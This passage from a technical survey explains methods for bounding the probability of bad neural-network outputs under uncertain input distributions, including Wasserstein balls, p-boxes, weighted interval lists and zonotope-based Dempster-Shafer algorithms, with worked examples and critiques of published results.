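Under Student's t the classifier was wrong only 5.7% of the time, well below 20%, yet the worst fifth of the margins had a negative average. A valid certificate for this margin would also have to cover Student's t, so unless the small negative value is sampling error, the experiment did not certify the margin in the table. Kishida's output condition for classification multiplies the margins over pairs of rival digits. This product is positive when the score for 6 is above both rivals' scores, but also when it is below both, so it is a doubtful test of correct classification. The experiment does illustrate how much heavy tails matter when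 the mean and covariance stay the same.

Size is the main practical limit. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one more, so the digit classifier needs 97 rows. Linking every pair of its hidden neurons adds 496 weights. A network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 256 neurons would need 2,321 rows and, even if only neurons in the same layer were linked, about 196,000 such weights.

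The mean and covariance also have to be correct. Kishida advises choosing ε with the size of the dataset in mind and checking the CVaR on held-out data, but neither step guarantees that the estimated moments are correct.

### Distributions near a reference

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where moving probability m over a distance d takes md units of work. For instance, shifting a whole distribution by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does moving 1% of it by 10. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of a chosen centre.

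Suppose X follows the central distribution and X′ follows another one in the ball. The cheapest rearrangement pairs them so that ‖X − X′‖ averages at most ρ. If the network f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, then ‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ averages at most Lρ. A non-negative quantity with average Lρ exceeds r with probability at most Lρ/r, so

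P(‖f(X) − f(X′)‖ > r) ≤ Lρ/r.

To use this, a verifier bounds the probability that the central distribution gives an output within r of the bad region, and adds Lρ/r.

The small network has L = 2. Suppose the central distribution has uniform, independent inputs, the radius is 0.01 and the bad outputs are the same as before. The probability of a bad output under the central distribution is 6.25%. The best choice of r is about 0.4. Under the central distribution, outputs fall in the bad region or within 0.4 of it 10.6% of the time, and Lρ/r adds 5%, which gives a bound of 15.6%. If the inputs must stay in the box, the exact worst case is about 12.7%, reached by moving the nearest safe inputs to points that produce bad outputs until the budget of 0.01 runs out.

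A single Lipschitz constant is often far too pessimistic, because it describes the steepest part of the function even if inputs rarely go there. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, reduce this problem. They divide the input space into regions and move all the probability π_k in region k to a single point c_k. Running these points through f gives the centre of the output ball, with no approximation at this step. For the radius, they find numbers α_k and β_k such that

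‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖² ≤ α_k ‖x − c_k‖² + β_k for every input x.

If θ is the error from replacing the central distribution with points, the output radius is at most

√(α_max (ρ + θ)² + Σ π_k β_k),

where α_max is the largest α_k. (The squares appear because this version of the distance averages squared distances and then takes the root.) Setting every α_k to L² and every β_k to 0 gives the plain Lipschitz bound, L(ρ + θ). At a point where the function may be steep but the probability is low, the method can set α_k to 0 and use a larger β_k, which counts only in proportion to π_k. The sigmoid function, for instance, has a slope of 0.25 at 0, but seen from c = 5 its average slope to any other point is at most 0.13. Linear bound propagation, familiar from CROWN, supplies the numbers.

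Their main experiments apply a function repeatedly and add noise, as in a control loop. The table gives bounds on the distance between the true distribution and an approximation with 100 points, along with an estimate from simulation:

| System | Step | Lipschitz bound | New bound | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network layer, 3 dimensions | 50 | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Mountain Car | 10 | 99.0 | 3.00 | 0.076 |
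| Mountain Car | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Four connected tanks (linear) | 50 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

The Mountain Car bound of 3.18 contains almost no information, because the model clamps both of the car's state variables to a range from −0.5 to 1.2. Apart from noise and a tiny correction, no two states can be more than 2.4 apart. The bound for the neural network layer is more useful, although it is still 16 times the simulated distance. Placing the points well also tightens the bound. In a test with four dimensions and 1,000 points, it was 0.21 with optimized positions and 0.62 with an even grid.

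*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) uses mixtures of Gaussians as centres instead of points, and its tests include networks with several hidden layers. If the function shrinks distances, the radius settles at a fixed value however many steps follow.

### Families learned from samples

The methods so far take the family of distributions as given. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a Wasserstein ball from data for a robot motion planner. It uses some samples to lay out a grid and counts how many of the remaining samples fall in each cell. Standard binomial intervals bound the true probability of each cell, and an optimization finds the largest distance that these intervals allow. With a chosen confidence, the ball contains the true distribution restricted to the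 grid, and the planner accounts separately for the probability outside the grid. Any guarantee proved from the ball holds only with that confidence.

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) fit sets around sampled trajectories of an unknown system, leaving room for each trajectory to move by up to R. If the distribution later shifts by a Wasserstein distance μ, the bound on the probability of leaving the sets rises by μ/R, the same form as Lρ/r. In tests with 3,000 shifted trajectories, the observed rate of leaving the sets always stayed below the bound. But the added term can be large. Their test allowed for a shift of 0.0243, so an R of 0.03, the size of the perturbations in their first experiment, would add 0.81 to the bound.

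Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, use a different family of distributions for simulated robots with neural controllers. In each member, the starting state comes from a fixed mixture of uniform distributions with probability 1 − α, and from any other distribution with probability α. If any starting state fails, the worst member puts the whole share α on failing states, so its failure rate is at least α. When α is above 5%, every member can therefore have a failure rate below 5% only if no starting state fails.

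The method trains three small networks to predict the robot's average reward, and treats the lowest and highest predictions as an envelope. A verifier called Sherlock finds where the envelope is widest, and new simulations from that area are used to improve the networks. After 20 rounds, Sherlock computes the lowest prediction, but its proof covers only the predicting networks and not the robot. The paper's theorem puts the reward inside a slightly widened envelope with probability at least 95% for every member of the family. This guarantee cannot hold for arbitrary networks, so it depends on how well training has fitted the envelope across the family. The 4,200 simulations support that fit but do not prove it.

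On ten simulated robots with 4 to 47 input dimensions, more than 99% of 20,000 test runs exceeded the computed lower bound. Dutta and colleagues compared their envelopes with conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes the test data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. When they changed the distribution, conformal prediction fell below its 95% target on six of the ten tasks, while the envelopes covered at least 99% on all ten. But conformal prediction had missed the target on four tasks even without the change, so the shift cannot explain the whole difference. The envelopes were also wider on most tasks, and 35 times as wide for the inverted pendulum.

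### What each family can express

The differences between the families are clearest when they represent the same knowledge. Suppose an engineer knows that an input is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, and wants to bound the probability that it is at least 3. The p-box, which bounds the CDF directly, gives 2.3%, the exact worst case. Keeping only the moments gives 20%, from the case where the mean is 1. A Wasserstein ball centred on the Gaussian with mean 0.5 needs a radius of 0.5 to contain all the possible Gaussians. It gives 35%, or 19% if the distance averages squared movements, because all the allowed movement can be used to push part of the distribution past 3.

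The ranking reverses when the result depends mainly on how two inputs vary together. Suppose two thermometer readings have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 degree each and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference has variance 0.02, so they differ by a degree or more at most 2% of the time. Separate p-boxes cannot record the correlation, so even if both readings are exactly Gaussian, the p-boxes cannot rule out a difference that large 62% of the time.

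| Fact about the inputs | Separate p-boxes | Mean and covariance | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input never leaves its range | Yes | No | No, unless added separately |
| Probability of exceeding a given threshold | Yes | Only through Cantelli's inequality | Only approximately |
| An unknown mean within an interval | Yes | No, the mean is fixed | Yes, with a large enough radius |
| Correlation between inputs | No | Yes | Approximately, through the centre |
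| A small average error of unknown form | Only for each input separately | No | Yes |

Bounds on the joint CDF can capture some dependence, but only very tight bounds determine a correlation. None of the three families can encode the fact that a distribution is Gaussian when its parameters are uncertain.

An engineer can convert moments into a p-box by applying Cantelli's inequality at every threshold, on both sides of the mean. For a single input and a single threshold, the p-box gives the same bound as the moments. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of a value of at least 3 is still at most 10%. But the p-box also contains distributions with a much larger variance, and it omits the correlations between inputs.

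## Cutting distribution bounds into weighted intervals

A p-box contains infinitely many distributions, so no program can send them through a network one at a time. The first of the three algorithms by Goubault and Putot replaces each input's p-box with a short list of weighted intervals and runs the network on these lists. Each step uses interval arithmetic and keeps track of the weights. The result is a guaranteed range for the probability that an output stays below a limit.

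### Building the list

An interval Dempster-Shafer structure (DSI) is a finite list of intervals, called focal elements, with positive weights that add up to 1. *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a two-step draw, first picking an interval at random according to the weights and then picking a value from inside that interval. The list doesn't specify how the value is picked within the interval, so it describes a set of distributions.

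To enclose a p-box with lower CDF L and upper CDF U, the algorithm uses N intervals of weight 1/N. Interval i is

[U⁻¹((i − 1)/N), L⁻¹(i/N)],

where F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of F, the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. For p = 0 it is the bottom of the range.

If a Gaussian input has standard deviation 1 and a mean anywhere from 0 to 1, U is the CDF for mean 0 and L is the CDF for mean 1. With N = 2, the DSI has two intervals, each with weight 1/2. The first is (−∞, 1], which ends at the median of L, and the second is [0, ∞), which starts at the median of U. The intervals overlap because the mean is uncertain. For a precisely known continuous distribution, neighbouring intervals only touch.

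The list encloses the p-box because the two-step draw can produce any distribution whose CDF F lies between L and U. Drawing p uniformly from 0 to 1 and returning the p-quantile of F gives a sample from F. For each i from 1 to N, p lies between (i − 1)/N and i/N with probability 1/N, and the returned value then lies in interval i. It is at least the left end because F never exceeds U, and at most the right end because F never falls below L.

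Going back from the list to a CDF takes two sums. P(X ≤ u) is at least the total weight of the intervals that end at or before u, because all of their values count. It is at most the total weight of the intervals that start at or before u, because only those can contribute:

Σ wᵢ (upper end ≤ u) ≤ P(X ≤ u) ≤ Σ wᵢ (lower end ≤ u).

In the Gaussian example, the p-box puts P(X ≤ 0.5) between 30.9% and 69.1%. The two intervals give only 0 to 100%. Four intervals, (−∞, 0.33], [−0.67, 1], [0, 1.67] and [0.67, ∞), give 25% to 75%. With N intervals, each bound differs from the p-box's by at most 1/N.

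An error of 1/N matters most for rare events. The last interval in the Gaussian example extends to ∞, so with 100 equal weights the upper bound on P(X ≥ 6) is 1%, although the true worst case is about three in ten million. Gray, Forets and colleagues note in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs* (2024) that the weights need not be equal, so an analyst can use finer intervals in the tails.

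The same two sums bound the probability of any event. The probability that X lies in a set S is at least the total weight of the intervals inside S (the belief) and at most the total weight of the intervals that touch S (the plausibility). Gray and colleagues use the intervals [0, 2], [0.5, 1.3] and [1, 3] with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. For S = [0, 2.5], the belief is 0.75 and the plausibility is 1.

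A list can contain more information than the CDF bounds computed from it. In this example, X lies in [0.4, 1.4] with probability at least 0.5, because the middle interval is inside that range. The CDF bounds alone guarantee only 0.25, since they also allow a variable that equals 0, 1.3, 2 or 3 with probability 0.25 each. An algorithm that converts a list to CDF bounds and back may therefore lose precision, though not soundness.

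### Arithmetic on the lists

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and adds a bias. Multiplying a DSI by a constant multiplies both ends of every interval, and swaps them if the constant is negative. Adding a bias shifts every interval, and neither step changes the probability weights.

To add two independent variables, the algorithm adds every interval of one to every interval of the other and multiplies their weights. If X has an interval [a, b] with weight w and Y has [c, d] with weight v, then X + Y has [a + c, b + d] with weight wv. This is a discrete version of the convolution of two distributions.

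If the dependence between two variables is unknown, the algorithm can't multiply their weights. The weight r_ij of each pair of intervals is then an unknown, restricted only in that each row and column of the r_ij must add up to the corresponding original weight. Bouissou and colleagues bound the sum's CDF by linear programming, using a method from Daniel Berleant and co-authors. This method resembles the grid calculation described earlier for constrained inputs, but it handles only two variables at once.

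For N equal weights, a direct formula also works. If the lower ends of X's intervals are sorted as a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_N and those of Y's as b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_N, the k-th lower end of the sum is the largest a_i + b_j with i + j = k + 1. If X + Y is below a_i + b_j, then X is below a_i or Y is below b_j. The first has probability at most (i − 1)/N and the second at most (j − 1)/N, so X + Y is below the k-th lower end with probability at most (k − 1)/N. Similarly, the k-th upper end is the smallest sum of X's i-th and Y's j-th sorted upper ends with i + j = k + N.

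Dependence can matter a great deal. *ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl*, a package by Gray and Ferson for the programming language Julia, performs this arithmetic, and Goubault and Putot use it for their first algorithm. *Announcing ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl* shows a sum of a standard Gaussian and a variable between 0 and 1 whose distribution is partly known. The table gives the probability that the sum lies between −3 and −1:

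| Assumed dependence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Independent | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Correlation of −0.7 | 2.5% to 6.5% |
| Unknown | 1.5% to 16.0% |

Goubault and Putot's algorithm chooses the right kind of addition by keeping a graph in which an edge joins any two dependent quantities. The algorithm connects each new quantity a layer computes to everything used to compute it. In a fully connected network, all neurons in a layer share the same inputs, so only the first layer can use the rule for independent variables.

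The graph records only dependence between pairs of variables, so it can miss dependence among three or more. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₃ = X₁X₂. Any two of these are independent, so the graph has no edges. The algorithm would add X₁ and X₂, treat X₃ as independent of the sum, and compute a probability of 1/8 that all three equal 1. The correct probability is 1/4, because X₃ is always 1 when the other two are. The guarantee therefore requires inputs that are independent as a group, not just in pairs.

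A ReLU replaces any negative endpoint of an interval with 0 and leaves the interval's weight unchanged, so [−2, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The result is always the tightest interval that contains all possible outputs. A zonotope, by contrast, needs a new noise symbol whenever the input could be either positive or negative.

Adding independent variables lengthens the lists, since two lists of 100 intervals produce 10,000 pairs and adding a third produces a million. To prevent this, the algorithm merges intervals after each operation, replacing several with one that covers them all and has their total weight. Merging can only enlarge the set of distributions. In one example, Bouissou and colleagues reduce a sum from 18 intervals to four. Precision depends on which intervals are merged. Merging [−3, 0] with [−2, 1] gives [−3, 1], but merging it with [0, 3] gives [−3, 3], which is twice as wide as either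 original.

Merging keeps the amount of computation moderate even with many inputs. A neuron with 784 inputs requires 783 additions of two lists, and each addition involves at most N² pairs. By contrast, the branch-and-bound verifiers described earlier may need a number of boxes that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The small network with two intervals per input

Suppose the inputs to the small network are uniform and independent. With N = 2, x₁ has the intervals [−2, 0] and [0, 2], and x₂ has [−1, 0] and [0, 1], all with weight 0.5. The first neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which gives four intervals with weight 0.25:

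| | −x₂ in [−1, 0] | −x₂ in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ in [−2, 0] | [−3, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| x₁ in [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 3] |

Merging each row leaves [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], each with weight 0.5, and the ReLU turns them into [0, 1] and [0, 3]. The second neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and ends up with the same weighted intervals. So each hidden value is guaranteed to be between 0 and 3, and to be at most 1 with probability at least 0.5.

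The outputs are y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂. The hidden values h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₁ and x₂, so the algorithm must allow any dependence between them. For y₁ it gets [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], each with weight 0.5. These intervals make sense because y₁ can be below −1 only if h₂ is above 1, which happens at most half the time. For y₂ it gets [0, 4] and [0, 6]. If h₁ is at most 1, y₂ is at most 4, because h₂ never exceeds 3.

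An output is bad if y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2. Only [−3, 1] contains values at or below −2, so P(y₁ ≤ −2) is between 0 and 0.5. Both intervals for y₂ contain values on either side of 2, so P(y₂ ≥ 2) is between 0 and 1. A bad output requires both conditions, so its probability is at most 0.5, whereas plain interval analysis could only return "unknown".

Multiplying the weights in the second layer would be an error because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. With enough intervals, a verifier that did this would calculate that y₂ exceeds 4 about 1% of the time, although y₂ never exceeds 4 in the real network.

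### Why more intervals stop helping

Goubault and Putot repeated the calculation with longer lists:

| Intervals per input | P(y₁ ≤ −2) | P(y₂ ≥ 2) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | under 0.001 |
| 10 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.7] | 0.001 |
| 100 | [0, 0.07] | [0.05, 0.52] | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | [0, 0.063] | [0.062, 0.502] | 2.4 |
| Exact answer | 0 | 0.25 | |

Using 1,000 intervals instead of 100 took about 100 times as long and barely changed the result. The bounds converge to [0, 0.0625] and [0.0625, 0.5] rather than to the exact answers.

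These limits arise because, after the first layer, the algorithm keeps a separate list for each hidden value but no record of how the two vary together. The true probability that h₂ is at least 2 is 6.25%, and h₁ is 0 half the time. Even with both exact distributions, h₁ could be 0 whenever h₂ is at least 2, so P(y₁ ≤ −2) could be as high as 6.25%. In the real network, h₂ can reach 2 only if x₁ is at least 1, and then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ is 0 only at the single point (1, 1).

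Similar reasoning gives the limits on the probability that y₂ is at least 2. It is at most 50%, because y₂ can only reach 2 if h₁ or h₂ is at least 1, and each of these has probability 25%. It is at least 6.25%, because y₂ is certainly at least 2 whenever h₂ is.

Gaussian inputs lead to the same problem. With 1,000 intervals and Gaussians cut off at the edges of the box, Goubault and Putot bounded P(y₂ ≥ 2) between 0.3% and 18.2%. The correct value is about 6.6%.

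The results are worse if the inputs may depend on each other. With uniform inputs and 100 intervals, the bounds are [0, 0.26] for P(y₁ ≤ −2) and [0, 1] for P(y₂ ≥ 2). The correct probabilities are 0 and 0.25 however the inputs are related, so the width of both ranges comes entirely from the method. The output y₁ can reach −2 only if x₂ equals 1, which has probability 0. Apart from cases with probability 0, y₂ is at least 2 exactly when x₁ is at least 1.

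Wide layers can make the loss larger. If 50 neurons each exceed some level 2% of the time, the separate lists are consistent with every input pushing at least one neuron above that level. The bounds for the next layer must cover this case, even if the same 2% of inputs push all 50 neurons above the level.

Using more intervals also doesn't narrow the range of possible outputs. For any N, some interval for h₁ starts at 0 and some interval for h₂ ends at 3, so the lowest interval for y₁ starts at −3. Goubault and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, the loss of precision when a box encloses a slanted shape. The pairs (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) fill a tilted rectangle, but separate intervals describe the whole square [−3, 3] × [−3, 3], which has 2.25 times the rectangle's area. Adding intervals reduces the weight near the ends of the range but doesn't remove it. For example, the upper bound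 on P(y₁ ≤ −2.5) never falls below 1.6%, although y₁ is never below −2.

The last difficulty is that safety properties usually combine several inequalities, while each list describes only one quantity. Under the milder limit from before, an output is bad if y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. For uniform, independent inputs, the first inequality holds with probability 10.9%, the second with 25%, and both with 6.25%. Even exact values for the first two probabilities would show only that the probability of a bad output is between 0 and 10.9%.

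Goubault and Putot take the smallest of the inequalities' separate upper bounds as an upper bound on the probability that all of them hold, which is sound. But their published formula also takes the smallest of the separate lower bounds as the lower bound, which is unsound. The correct lower bound is Fréchet's, described earlier. The mistake doesn't change the result for the small network, because the lower bound for y₁ ≤ −2 is already 0.

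### Origins in risk analysis and program analysis

The arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. Gray and colleagues trace p-boxes back to work by Kolmogorov and Makarov, who bounded the CDF of a sum of two variables with unknown dependence. The quantile construction above comes from the 1990 paper by Williamson and Downs. *Automatically Verified Reasoning with Both Intervals and Probability Density* (Berleant, 1994) covers calculations that combine a value known only within an interval with another that has a probability density. Risk analysts call the approach probability bounds analysis and use it when they have too little evidence to assume a precise distribution or independence. According to Ferson and Siegrist in *Verified computation with probabilities*, analysts usually make these two assumptions for mathematical convenience.

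Goubault and Putot came to the method from program analysis, which proves facts about a program without running it on every input. *Probabilistic affine forms* (Bouissou, Goubault and Putot, 2010) describes a French project, begun in October 2009, on using probabilistic information to analyse numerical programs. Such programs often take inputs from sensors, whose noise is only partly known. Adje, Bouissou and colleagues later extended Dempster-Shafer structures into a framework for whole programs and proved it correct in *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs*.

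Others applied related methods to computer arithmetic. In *Discrete Choice in the Presence of Numerical Uncertainties*, Lohar, Darulova and colleagues bound the probability that noise or rounding causes a program to make the wrong decision. *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations* (2021) adds quantities in the same two ways as Goubault and Putot, multiplying weights when the quantities are independent and using linear programming when they are dependent. It also stores a trace of how the program computed each quantity and uses it in later dependent operations.

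The 2011 paper by Bouissou and colleagues already showed that plain weighted intervals can give very loose bounds. Its main example is a Butterworth filter, a short program that processes a signal. At each step, the program multiplies its last output by about 1.72, subtracts about 0.75 times the output before that, and adds a combination of the three latest inputs. The inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. After 15 steps, simulated outputs stayed between −3.25 and 3.25, but the bounds computed with weighted intervals were −233,000 and 233,000.

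The two previous outputs are closely related, so the subtraction cancels much of their size. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that relationship, so its bounds must also cover cases where the two terms reinforce each other. The bounds therefore roughly double in width at every step. With ten intervals per input, the average width of the weighted intervals was about 11,000 after 10 steps and 18 million after 20.

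Using more intervals hardly helped here either. For 30 steps of the filter, going from 20 to 30 intervals per input reduced the average width only from 27.9 billion to 25.8 billion, while the running time rose from 5 to 72 seconds. Bouissou and colleagues addressed this by writing every variable as an affine expression in shared noise symbols, as a zonotope does, and attaching the weighted intervals to the symbols instead of the variables.

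## Weighted zonotopes for independent inputs

Goubault and Putot's other two algorithms use zonotopes to keep some of the information that plain weighted intervals lose. The probabilistic zonotope algorithm is faster, but on the small network only the zonotopic Dempster-Shafer algorithm gives bounds that approach the exact answers.

### One zonotope with weighted noise symbols

A probabilistic zonotope is an ordinary zonotope whose noise symbols have weighted intervals instead of the single range [−1, 1]. Suppose x₁ = 1 + ε₁ − ε₂ and x₂ = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where ε₁ lies in [−1, 1] and ε₂ in [−0.1, 0.1]. Then x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 − 0.5ε₂, which lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Using separate ranges for x₁ and x₂ would give much wider bounds, −1.15 and 3.15. The weights on ε₂ also apply to the sum, so if ε₂ is negative half the time, x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 1 half the time.

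For a network, the algorithm ignores the weights at first. It takes the smallest box that contains all the input intervals and runs the ordinary zonotope analysis on it. For the small network this gives the same expressions as before:

y₁ = −ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄

y₂ = 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.75ε₃ + 0.75ε₄.

This step is the first to use the weights. With uniform inputs and two intervals per input, ε₁ and ε₂ both get the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1], each with weight 0.5. The symbols ε₃ and ε₄ come from the ReLUs, and the algorithm has no information about their distributions, so each symbol gets the single interval [−1, 1] with weight 1. This is sound even though ε₃ and ε₄ depend on the inputs, because adding an interval of weight 1 only widens the other intervals.

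The intervals for y₁ are [−2.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, 2.5], and those for y₂ are [−2, 3] and [0, 5], each with weight 0.5. So P(y₁ ≤ −2) is at most 0.5, and P(y₂ ≥ 2) could be anything from 0 to 1. Plain weighted intervals gave the same answer.

With more intervals, the bounds approach [0, 0.25] for P(y₁ ≤ −2) and [0, 0.75] for P(y₂ ≥ 2). The terms in ε₃ and ε₄ can lower y₁ by 1.5, so however finely the algorithm divides ε₂, it must count every input with ε₂ ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the total, as possibly giving y₁ ≤ −2. These limits are looser than those of plain weighted intervals, which were [0, 0.0625] and [0.0625, 0.5].

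If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, then with 100 intervals per input the probabilistic zonotope gives [0, 0.26] and [0, 0.76], while plain weighted intervals give [0, 0.26] and [0, 1]. The zonotope results are the same as for independent inputs because each output contains only one of the two input symbols.

Probabilistic zonotopes did much better in their original use, on programs such as the Butterworth filter. The filter only adds values and multiplies them by constants, so it creates no symbols with unknown distributions. In a network, every ReLU whose input can have either sign creates one. The method is still fast, because it needs only one pass through the network and leaves the slow arithmetic on weighted intervals until the end. With 1,000 intervals per input, Goubault and Putot's analysis took 1.2 seconds, half as long as with plain weighted intervals.

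### One zonotope for every combination of intervals

The third algorithm uses the weighted intervals to cut up the input box before the analysis starts. It forms a box from every combination of one interval per input and gives each box the product of its intervals' weights. It then turns each box into a zonotope and sends it through the network separately. The resulting list of weighted zonotopes is a zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure (DSZ).

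With two intervals per input, the small network needs four zonotopes, each with weight 0.25. In the box where x₁ is in [0, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], x₁ = 1 + ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The second neuron receives x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0, 3], so its ReLU changes nothing. The first receives x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 2], so its ReLU needs a new symbol. The first output is

y₁ = −5/6 − ε₁/3 − 5ε₂/6 + ε₃/3,

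with the range [−2.33, 0.67]. The output ranges of all four zonotopes are:

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−0.67, 1] | [−0.67, 1] |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0.67] | [−0.67, 1] |
| [0, 2] | [−1, 0] | [−0.67, 2.33] | [0, 4.33] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−2.33, 0.67] | [0, 4.33] |

As with intervals, the total weight of the zonotopes wholly inside an event is the lower bound on its probability, and the total weight of those that touch it is the upper bound. Only the last zonotope can reach y₁ ≤ −2, and it isn't wholly inside, so P(y₁ ≤ −2) is between 0 and 0.25. Two zonotopes reach y₂ ≥ 2, but neither is wholly inside, so P(y₂ ≥ 2) is between 0 and 0.5. A bad output must meet both conditions, and only the last zonotope can reach the first, so the probability of a bad output is between 0 and 0.25.

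The two-step draw from the previous section explains why these bounds are sound. If the inputs are independent, the intervals are also picked independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of its intervals' weights. Whatever values the second step gives, the output lies in the zonotope for that combination.

The argument still holds when the boxes overlap, so it also covers imprecise distributions. Suppose x₁ is uniform and x₂ is known only to lie in [−1, 1] and have a median between 0 and 0.5. The two intervals for x₂ are then [−1, 0.5] and [0, 1], which overlap. The zonotope for x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1] is still the only one that reaches y₁ ≤ −2, so a bad output has probability at most 0.25 for every such x₂. The true worst case is 0.125, when x₂ equals 1 half the time.

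The bounds are only guaranteed, however, if the inputs are independent. Under the milder limit, an output is bad if y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. With uniform inputs and 100 intervals each, the counting rule gives a probability of a bad output between 6.25% and 6.76%. If x₂ always equals x₁/2, each input still has the same distribution, but the probability is 25%. Goubault and Putot list removing this restriction as future work.

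### Events with several conditions

Of the 10,000 zonotopes, 625 lie wholly inside the bad region and 676 touch it, so the DSZ gives a range of 6.25% to 6.76% for independent inputs. The exact answer is 6.25%. The range is much narrower than the 0 to 10.9% that even perfect separate lists for y₁ and y₂ would give, because each zonotope describes both outputs for the same set of inputs.

The algorithm tests whether a zonotope touches an event by checking the range of each output separately, or of each row of Hy when the property combines outputs. This is fast and sound but can count a zonotope that misses the event. For example, no input to the small network gives both y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≤ 1, and the last zonotope in the table contains no such output either. But its range for y₁ extends below −2 and its range for y₂ extends below 1, so the algorithm reports a probability of up to 0.25. Solving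 a small linear program for each zonotope would reduce this bound to 0.

### What happens with more intervals

Goubault and Putot compared the algorithms on the small network with increasing numbers of intervals. The figures below are from the version of their table that they corrected after reviewers reran the code:

| Inputs | Intervals per input | One zonotope, P(y₁ ≤ −2) | One zonotope, P(y₂ ≥ 2) | DSZ, P(y₁ ≤ −2) | DSZ, P(y₂ ≥ 2) | DSZ time (s) |
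|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.5] | under 0.001 |
| Uniform | 10 | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.03] | [0.2, 0.3] | under 0.001 |
| Uniform | 100 | [0, 0.26] | [0, 0.76] | [0, 0.0014] | [0.25, 0.26] | 0.026 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | [0, 0.251] | [0, 0.751] | [0, 0.000003] | [0.25, 0.251] | 3 |
| Gaussian | 10 | [0, 0.1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.01] | [0, 0.1] | under 0.001 |
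| Gaussian | 100 | [0, 0.07] | [0, 0.94] | [0, 0.0004] | [0.06, 0.07] | 0.026 |
| Gaussian | 1,000 | [0, 0.067] | [0, 0.934] | [0.00006, 0.00011] | [0.066, 0.067] | 3 |

For uniform inputs, the exact probabilities are 0 and 0.25, and the DSZ bounds approach both. The DSZ took about as long as plain weighted intervals.

The DSZ converges because smaller boxes cause less ReLU error. A box needs an approximation only if some ReLU's input can be either positive or negative over that box. With two intervals per input, all four boxes need one. With 10 intervals, 20 of the 100 boxes do, and with 1,000 intervals, 2,000 of the million do. These are the boxes that the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ pass through.

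The remaining width comes from boxes that cross or touch the edge of the event. As before, y₂ ≥ 2 holds exactly when x₁ ≥ 1. With 1,000 intervals, a single interval of x₁ ends at 1, and the zonotopes built from it touch the event without lying inside it. Their total weight is 0.001, which is the width of the reported range.

Neither of the other algorithms benefits in this way. Plain weighted intervals still lose the connection between the hidden values after the first layer, and the probabilistic zonotope passes the whole input box through the ReLUs at once, so both algorithms' errors are as large with 1,000 intervals as with two.

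However, this convergence depends on the boxes shrinking, which they don't do when a distribution is imprecise. If a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has a mean anywhere from 0 to 1, every interval in its list is at least 1 wide, however long the list. Suppose x₁ is uniform and x₂ could have any distribution on [−1, 1], as long as it is independent of x₁. Then P(y₁ ≤ −1.5) is at most 37.5%, which it reaches when x₂ always equals 1. The DSZ algorithm's upper bound never falls below 50%, however finely it divides x₁, because every box spans the full range of x₂ and the ReLUs remain approximate.

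That excess comes from the method, not from ignorance about x₂. The verifier could remove it by cutting each box into pieces along x₂ and counting the whole box if any piece touches the event. The pieces wouldn't need their own weights, but the verifier would have to analyse many more zonotopes.

### A Gaussian cut off at the edges

With 1,000 intervals, the Gaussian row lists P(y₁ ≤ −2) as between 0.00006 and 0.00011. This cannot be right for a continuous distribution on the box, because y₁ reaches −2 only if x₂ equals 1.

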